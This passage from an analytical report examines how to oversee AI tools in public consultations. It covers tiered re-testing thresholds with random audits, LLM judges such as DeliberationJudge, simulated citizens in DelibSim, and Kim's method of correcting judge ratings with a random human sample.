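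Parts of the rule already make this harder. The measured change in output determines the level, so calling an edit "minor" has no effect. Each version is compared with the last validated one, so splitting a large change into smaller ones doesn't hide its total effect. Neither safeguard protects against a bad threshold or a weakened test set, so the department needs to give up some control over both. An outside body, such as a national statistics office, could hold the secret part of the test set and run it. The standing panel could approve the thresholds once a year, and any later change to them would go to the panel automatically. This would bring the panel close to L4 in Ovadya and colleagues' framework.

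Random audits would discourage whatever abuse remains. Suppose the department classifies 20 changes a year as too small for a panel, and four of them should have gone to one. If the outside body picks five of the 20 at random and sends them to the panel anyway, the chance that it picks at least one of the four is

1 − (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 72%.

If only one change was wrongly classified, an audit has just a 25% chance of catching it, so audits work better against repeated misclassification than against a single well-chosen evasion. To catch those, panel members need the power to call in any change that looks suspicious in the public log. They might use this power too often at first, and the department could reasonably cap the number of calls each year.

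Thresholds can't stop an uncooperative government from running its own tests and keeping the results private. Full re-testing has the same weakness, because a department could just as easily choose a sympathetic panel or ignore its findings. But tiers give the department more places to hide a decision, which is a reason to have someone else write them.

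## Can automated judges or simulated citizens stand in for a panel?

Sending four model upgrades and two prompt edits a year to online panels would still cost about £36,000, and each round would take two weeks. Software might reduce the cost and time further. An LLM judge could rate the component's output in place of people, or LLM agents could simulate citizens. A more cautious plan is to have a judge rate everything and people rate a random sample, then use the people's ratings to correct the judge's.

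### A judge for lists of themes

The Department for Transport used its automated judge only to decide whether a theme on CAT's list meant the same as one on the human researchers' list. The department evaluated the judge before relying on it, but CAT's blind recall of 75% still depends on the judge's matches.

Small errors add up because the judge compares each of the researchers' themes with every theme CAT proposed. Suppose CAT proposed ten themes and the judge wrongly declares a match in 2% of pairs. A theme CAT missed then has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of getting a false match. If the judge also finds every true match, a reported recall of 75% means a real recall of about 69%.

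An error like this does little harm when developers compare two versions of a prompt if it affects both equally, but it might not. If one version produces broader themes, the judge could accept "cost" as a match for several of the researchers' themes, and recall would rise even though CAT had found nothing new. Developers should therefore have people check a few dozen of the judge's matches whenever the style of the themes changes.

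### How well can a judge predict what people think of a summary?

Judging whether a summary represents someone is harder, since people can reasonably differ about it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests LLM judges on this task with a data set called DeliberationBank. The researchers asked 3,000 Americans to write down their opinions on technology, social media and public policy, with 300 people answering each of ten questions. Five LLMs then summarised samples of these opinions, producing 750 summaries.

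Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: how well it represented their opinion, how informative and how neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymakers to use. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers gave general-purpose LLMs the same opinions, summaries and instructions as the people. The correlation between the LLMs' answers and the people's was at most 0.4 for any quality, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Larger models did better than small ones.

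The researchers then built their own judge, DeliberationJudge, by further training DeBERTa, a small language model, on 3,600 of the human annotations. From a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts a rating for each of the four qualities. On the 900 annotations held back from training, its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgements, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeliberationJudge took 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the LLM judges took more than eight.

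A correlation of 0.48 means that the judge's scores account for roughly 23% (0.48²) of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the rest is noise that no judge could predict, because someone who gives a summary 4 today might give it 3 tomorrow. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so we can't tell from the data how much of the unexplained variation is noise and how much is error by the judge.

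Averaging over many ratings removes much of the noise. The researchers ranked the five LLMs that had written the summaries, once by people's ratings and once by DeliberationJudge's. The two rankings were identical for informativeness and nearly identical for neutrality and suitability for policy, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for each. The correlation was only 0.60 for representativeness, the quality that matters most if a summary is meant to represent people's views. A random ordering of five models would do at least that well 17.5% of the time.

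That result should make readers cautious about the ranking that followed, in which DeliberationJudge scored summaries by 18 LLMs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages ran from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 close behind. The published margins of error, about ±0.005, show how much the judge's scores varied but don't account for the judge being wrong. A city could reasonably use the ranking to rule out the weakest models, but not to choose among the best.

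### Minority views, as a judge sees them

The same researchers used DeliberationJudge to check whether summaries neglect minority opinions. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics, American tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries scored lower on representativeness for participants who said theirs did. The gap was up to 0.08 points for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

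People don't always know whether their opinion is unusual, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that differed in meaning from the others, such as one that welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race. For most models, summaries represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 points for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. The people identified by the software and those who considered their own opinion unusual overlapped by less than 10%.

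These are gaps in predicted ratings, because the researchers didn't ask the minority participants what they thought of the summaries. The true gap could be smaller, because people who considered themselves a minority often wrote hesitantly ("I'm not sure"), and the judge may give any summary a low score when the opinion is vague. The true gap could also be larger if a judge trained mostly on common opinions underestimates how much a missing point bothers someone with a rare opinion.

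A city that wants to know whether its summaries serve minorities would have to ask some members of those minorities. This weakens the case for replacing a panel, because minority concerns are one of the main reasons for having one.

### Predicting votes

LLMs may do better at predicting which statements someone supports. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a follow-up to the abortion-policy trial, Fish and colleagues tested this on an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where residents had posted comments and voted on one another's. For each of the 51 residents who had upvoted at least five of other people's comments and downvoted at least five, they randomly picked five upvoted comments and five downvoted ones. GPT-4o then used the resident's own comments to predict how much the resident would approve of each of the ten.

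For 84% of the residents (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 92.1%), the average prediction was higher for the statements they had upvoted than for those they had downvoted. Guessing would achieve 50%, so this is good evidence that the predictions contain information about people's views. But the test compares averages of five votes, so a resident could count as a success even if several predictions were wrong. It also included only residents who had written and voted enough to qualify, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o would predict the views of someone who had left one short comment.

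The follow-up also relaxes the original proof's assumption that the LLM predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. Suppose every prediction is within β points of the person's true rating, and the LLM makes no mistakes in writing statements. The new procedure then guarantees that the members of any group large enough to claim a statement cannot all rate some other statement at θ or higher while all rating their own below θ − 2β. The gap is 2β because the LLM can underestimate their ratings of the other statement by up to β and overestimate their ratings of their own by up to β.

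If predictions can be off by one point, a group may therefore get a statement that its members rate two points lower than one they could have claimed. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure relying on such predictions can guarantee a smaller gap. This guarantee depends on the largest error, but the abortion trial measured the average error, 0.93 points, so a few people whose views the LLM badly misreads could still lose their statement.

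Fish and colleagues couldn't feasibly ask users to rate the new slates, so they used an LLM judge. The judge and the predictor inside the procedure both used GPT-4o, but the judge had different instructions that made it reason step by step. The judge scored the new procedure above four alternatives on all four data sets, three of drug reviews and one from Bowling Green.

The judge was also right for 84% of the 51 residents. The judge and the predictor were both right for 39 residents, both wrong for four, and disagreed about the other eight. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong for only about one resident. The sample is small, but this suggests that a second judge built on the same model is not a fully independent check.

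### When judges agree with one another

Agreement among automated judges from different companies shows reliability, meaning that they give consistent answers, but not validity, meaning that they measure the right thing. Three judges that all reward long summaries would agree closely about which summary is best, even if residents preferred a short one.

The clearest recent example is from law. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students compared the model's analyses with the court's and rated how comprehensive each step was. Three LLM judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, did the same.

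The judges agreed with one another more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. But each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average rating, at between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges' consistency reflected a pattern the models share rather than agreement with human judgement.

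The students' low agreement with one another makes this result weaker evidence against the judges. The students were within one point of one another 87% of the time, but most of their ratings were near the top of the scale, where chance agreement is high, and the average of their three ratings is a noisy benchmark. By a standard formula, its reliability is 3 × 0.09 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23, so even a judge that matched the students' shared view exactly would have an expected correlation of only √0.23, or 0.48, with their average. The best judge's 0.33 is closer to that ceiling than to 1.

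The students and the judges also ranked the study's three prompts in the same order. DeliberationJudge similarly predicted individual ratings only moderately well but was better at ranking models on most qualities. A judge may therefore help developers choose which of two prompts to develop further, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a particular summary is fair to the people in it. The study with the students covered only 22 cases, so even the ranking needs checking elsewhere.

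### Can LLM agents play the citizens?

Simulated citizens would replace more of the panel's work than automated judges would. A developer could instruct one LLM agent to answer as a night-shift worker and another as a shopkeeper, have them discuss a road charge, and repeat this overnight for every new version of a tool. The agents don't get tired or drop out, but their discussion may not be a reliable guide to what residents would say.

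*Can LLMs deliberate?* presents DelibSim, the simulation system behind the 1,980 five-agent runs in Flechtner's study. The agents held a discussion in 1,320 runs. In the other 660, the baseline runs, they only answered the study's survey twice. An automated scorer rated the quality of the discussions, including respect and justification, at 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for discussions from a real deliberative poll. A reader could easily take the transcripts for evidence of good deliberation.

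Groups of LLM agents started with a narrower range of views than people in citizens' assemblies. Flechtner treats each participant's survey answers as a point in space, with one dimension for each question, and calculates the average distance between pairs of participants. Before the discussion, this distance was 18.8 for the people and about 6.5 for the agents. Discussion reduced it by 1.21 among the people and increased it slightly among the agents.

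The design probably explains part of the gap. Most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner used the setting that makes a model's output vary least. Groups in which each agent came from a different model family are a fairer comparison, but their average distance was still only about 9.5, half the human figure.

The agents also did worst on contested topics, where a city would most want help. Flechtner measured how much discussion raised the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares participants' agreement on considerations with their agreement on policies. The index rose by an average of 0.029 for agents whose prompt described good deliberation, and by 0.099 for people. The agents' largest gain, about 0.24, was on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their index fell on contested topics such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

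In a small pilot with 60 discussions, three topics and two models, giving the agents different personalities raised the average distance to 27.7, well above the human 18.8, but didn't improve the index. Flechtner grouped real assembly members by their survey answers and wrote a profile of each group's values for an agent to follow. During a discussion, people mainly bring their policy rankings closer together, whereas these agents' policy rankings hardly moved and only their ratings of the considerations converged.

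The jump from about 7.5 to 27.7 is itself a problem, because if a prompt can make the agents either much less or much more diverse than real people, an organiser can't infer the population's diversity from theirs. To set the agents' diversity correctly, the organiser would need survey data from real residents, as Flechtner did, and collecting such data is a large part of a panel's purpose.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated citizens with participants in a real deliberative poll. The simulated answers often clustered much more tightly than the human ones. The simulation also frequently got the differences between demographic groups wrong, including which groups were most supportive.

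That second error would be more harmful in a test of a consultation tool. An organiser who knows that simulated answers are too uniform can allow for it. But if a simulation indicates that disabled residents like a draft, when they actually dislike it more than anyone else, the organiser has no reason to ask them.

### Simulation as rehearsal

*The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026) proposes the more modest use of simulations to support human judgement instead of replacing it. It suggests using them to train facilitators and to advise policymakers when there is little time to consult.

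Training is the easier use to defend, because a new facilitator could practise on simulated residents before meeting real ones, and mistakes would do no harm. Testing a panel's materials is also easier to defend. If LLM agents regularly confuse two of the answers on a form, the organiser can review the wording before 770 people see it. Developers could also have agents write awkward responses, such as sarcastic ones or ones with four points at once, and check that the tool doesn't crash.

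In all these cases, people can verify the problems a rehearsal turns up, such as a confusing question. But a rehearsal without problems is weak evidence that the real event will have none. Flechtner found that LLM agents rarely defended incompatible positions and almost never used sarcasm or insults, so a facilitator who had practised only on them would be poorly prepared for a public meeting about a road charge.

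Using simulations to advise policymakers in a hurry is riskier. A minister who has two days to decide can't wait for a panel, and a simulated discussion might raise an argument that officials had overlooked. Officials could check that argument on its merits. But they couldn't check a claim that most shopkeepers would accept the charge, and a minister under time pressure may not distinguish between the two. It would be safer to pass on the arguments without any count of who supported them.

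### Letting people rate a random sample

LLM judges provide some useful information about people's ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a way to use it without trusting the judge.

Kim objects to the usual practice, in which researchers compare an automated judge with experts on whatever examples are convenient and, if agreement passes some threshold, rely on the judge alone. They then stop using human ratings, even though those are what they wanted to know. In Kim's two-stage design, the judge first rates every item, and people then rate a random sample, to estimate the average rating people would have given if they had rated everything.

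For an average, Kim's estimator comes to

estimate = (1 ÷ N) × sum over all items of [mᵢ + (δᵢ ÷ πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − mᵢ)],

where:

- N is the number of items the judge rates
- mᵢ is the human rating that the judge's score predicts for item i, which in the simplest case is the score itself
- Yᵢ is the rating a person gives item i
- δᵢ is 1 if a person rates item i, and 0 if nobody does
- πᵢ is the probability of choosing item i for human rating, which the organiser sets

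The first part, mᵢ, is the prediction for each item. The second part corrects the predictions for items that people rated. Dividing by πᵢ makes each rated item also represent similar items that people didn't rate. If people rate one item in 30, each correction counts 30 times.

Suppose a city wants to know how well a consultation summary represents residents, on a scale from 1 to 5. It has 2,000 pairs, each containing one resident's response and the summary. An automated judge's ratings of all 2,000 pairs average 4.1. On a random 65 pairs, the residents' ratings average 3.7 and the judge's average 4.0, so the judge's ratings are 0.3 too high on average. The estimate for all 2,000 pairs is therefore 4.1 − 0.3, or 3.8.

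Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it works if either the model that predicts human ratings or the probability of choosing each item is correct. The organiser draws the sample and so knows these probabilities exactly. A bad judge therefore makes the estimate less precise, but not systematically too high or too low.

### How many human ratings are enough?

To plan a test, the organiser first works out how many human ratings it would need without a judge, and calls this number n*. The judge's help then gives the same precision when

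σ² ÷ n* = (1 ÷ N) × [σ² + ((1 − π) ÷ π) × σ² × (1 − ρ²)].

Here σ² is the variance of the human ratings, π is the share of items that people rate, and ρ² is the squared correlation between people's ratings and the judge's predictions of them. The organiser estimates ρ² in a pilot and calls the estimate R². The first term in the square brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all N items. The second is the uncertainty added by having people rate only some of them, and it shrinks as the judge improves.

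The variance cancels out. If n is the number of human ratings, π is n ÷ N, and the formula becomes

n = N ÷ [1 + (N ÷ n* − 1) ÷ (1 − R²)].

In Kim's example, the target is equivalent to 200 human ratings, R² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 items. Then N ÷ n* − 1 is 9, and dividing by 1 − R², which is 0.3, gives 30. Adding 1 gives 31, so the number of human ratings needed, n, is 2,000 ÷ 31, or 65 after rounding up, and the judge replaces about two-thirds of the 200 human ratings.

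More automated ratings hardly help beyond that point, because n approaches a floor of n* × (1 − R²) as N grows. Here the floor is 200 × 0.3, or 60.

The saving depends heavily on R², and a value of 0.7 requires a correlation of about 0.84 between the judge and people. The judges tested on DeliberationBank have much lower correlations. The next table applies Kim's formula to them, with the same target of 200 and 2,000 automated ratings. The results are approximate because the published figures are rank correlations.

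| | Correlation with people | R² | Human ratings needed | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.04 | 193 | 192 |
| DeliberationJudge | 0.48 | 0.23 | 158 | 154 |
| Kim's example | 0.84 | 0.70 | 65 | 60 |

A general-purpose judge would save the organiser seven ratings out of 200. The trained judge would save 42, but training it took 3,600 human annotations. Collecting that many makes sense for a judge that many organisations share, but not for one city's road charge.

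The money saved is also modest if human ratings are cheap. Suppose a city has 3,850 responses and wants the precision of 385 human ratings. With a judge as good as DeliberationJudge, it would need 304 human ratings. Paying 81 fewer people at £4.29 each would save about £350, but planning and analysis would still cost £2,700. The method saves more where each rating takes an expert several minutes. It also needs a written opinion from everyone whose rating the judge predicts, so it can't cover residents who never responded.

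### Spending the ratings where the judge is weak

A judge may be good at some kinds of item and bad at others. Kim cites a study in which an LLM's agreement with experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. The organiser can therefore divide the items into groups, called strata, and have people rate a larger share of the items in groups where the judge does poorly.

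Kim works through a case with two strata of 500 items each and the same target of 200. R² is 0.8 in the first stratum and 0.3 in the second. The design with the fewest ratings has people rate 33 items in the first and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Sampling both at the same rate would take about 102. A very poor allocation, with 150 ratings in the first stratum, where the judge already does well, and 45 in the second, takes 195 to reach the target.

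The best sampling rate for each stratum is proportional to √(1 − R²), assuming human ratings vary equally in both strata. In the example, the rates are about 6.5% and 12.1%. Kim finds that stratifying can save up to 12.9% of the human ratings when R² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

All these designs aim for a precise overall average, which isn't enough for a democratic component. Suppose the 500 items with the low R² are responses from disabled residents. A design with 61 ratings from them could estimate the overall average well but their average imprecisely. To estimate their average as precisely as 200 human ratings would, the city needs 160 of the 500 to rate the summary. It would need only 59 if the judge predicted their views as well as other people's, with an R² of 0.8.

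An automated judge that is less accurate for minorities saves the least recruitment among the people who are hardest to recruit. An organiser who sets one target for the whole city would not notice this, because the formula would show the target as met.

### What the correction can't fix

Kim's method takes human ratings as the standard. It assumes that the thing being measured is well defined and that disagreement between raters is noise, and Kim acknowledges that it doesn't deal with unreliable raters. But the experts who labelled consultation responses often disagreed because a remark could reasonably be read in two ways. In such cases, the method would precisely estimate the average rater's answer, which may not resolve the disagreement.

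The correction would also reproduce any bias in how the organiser collected the ratings. If reviewers see the tool's ticks before they answer, as Consult's reviewers did, the correction moves the judge's scores towards ratings anchored on those ticks. Reviewers therefore have to rate blind, and the organiser must choose the human sample at random. Replacing people who decline with people who are easier to reach would break the guarantee, because the organiser would no longer know the real probability of choosing each item.

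A second difficulty is that R² comes from a pilot that tested an earlier version of the component. A judge that learned from one model's summaries may be worse at rating another's. Suppose a department plans for an R² of 0.7 and collects 65 human ratings, but after a model upgrade the true value is 0.4. Its estimate will be as precise as one based on 106 human ratings instead of the planned 200, and the margin of error will be 37% wider than planned.

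The department can detect this by comparing the judge's predictions with the 65 human ratings. It should calculate the margin from those differences, not from the pilot, and collect more ratings if the margin is too wide. Here it would need 125 in total. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R², which requires a few more ratings but avoids a second round.

Developers can also make a judge less accurate by using it to choose prompts. If they try many and keep the one with the highest automated score, they will tend to pick one whose outputs the judge overrates. Suppose the judge's average rating rises from 4.1 to 4.5 while residents' average rating stays at 3.8. Developers who relied on the judge alone would report an improvement. The human sample would show that the judge's overestimate had grown from 0.3 to 0.7, provided that the developers hadn't used the residents' ratings to choose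 the prompt.

A drafting component writes new text each time, so developers can't reuse old ratings. Even with Kim's optimistic R², the organiser would need 65 new human ratings to test each version to this standard.
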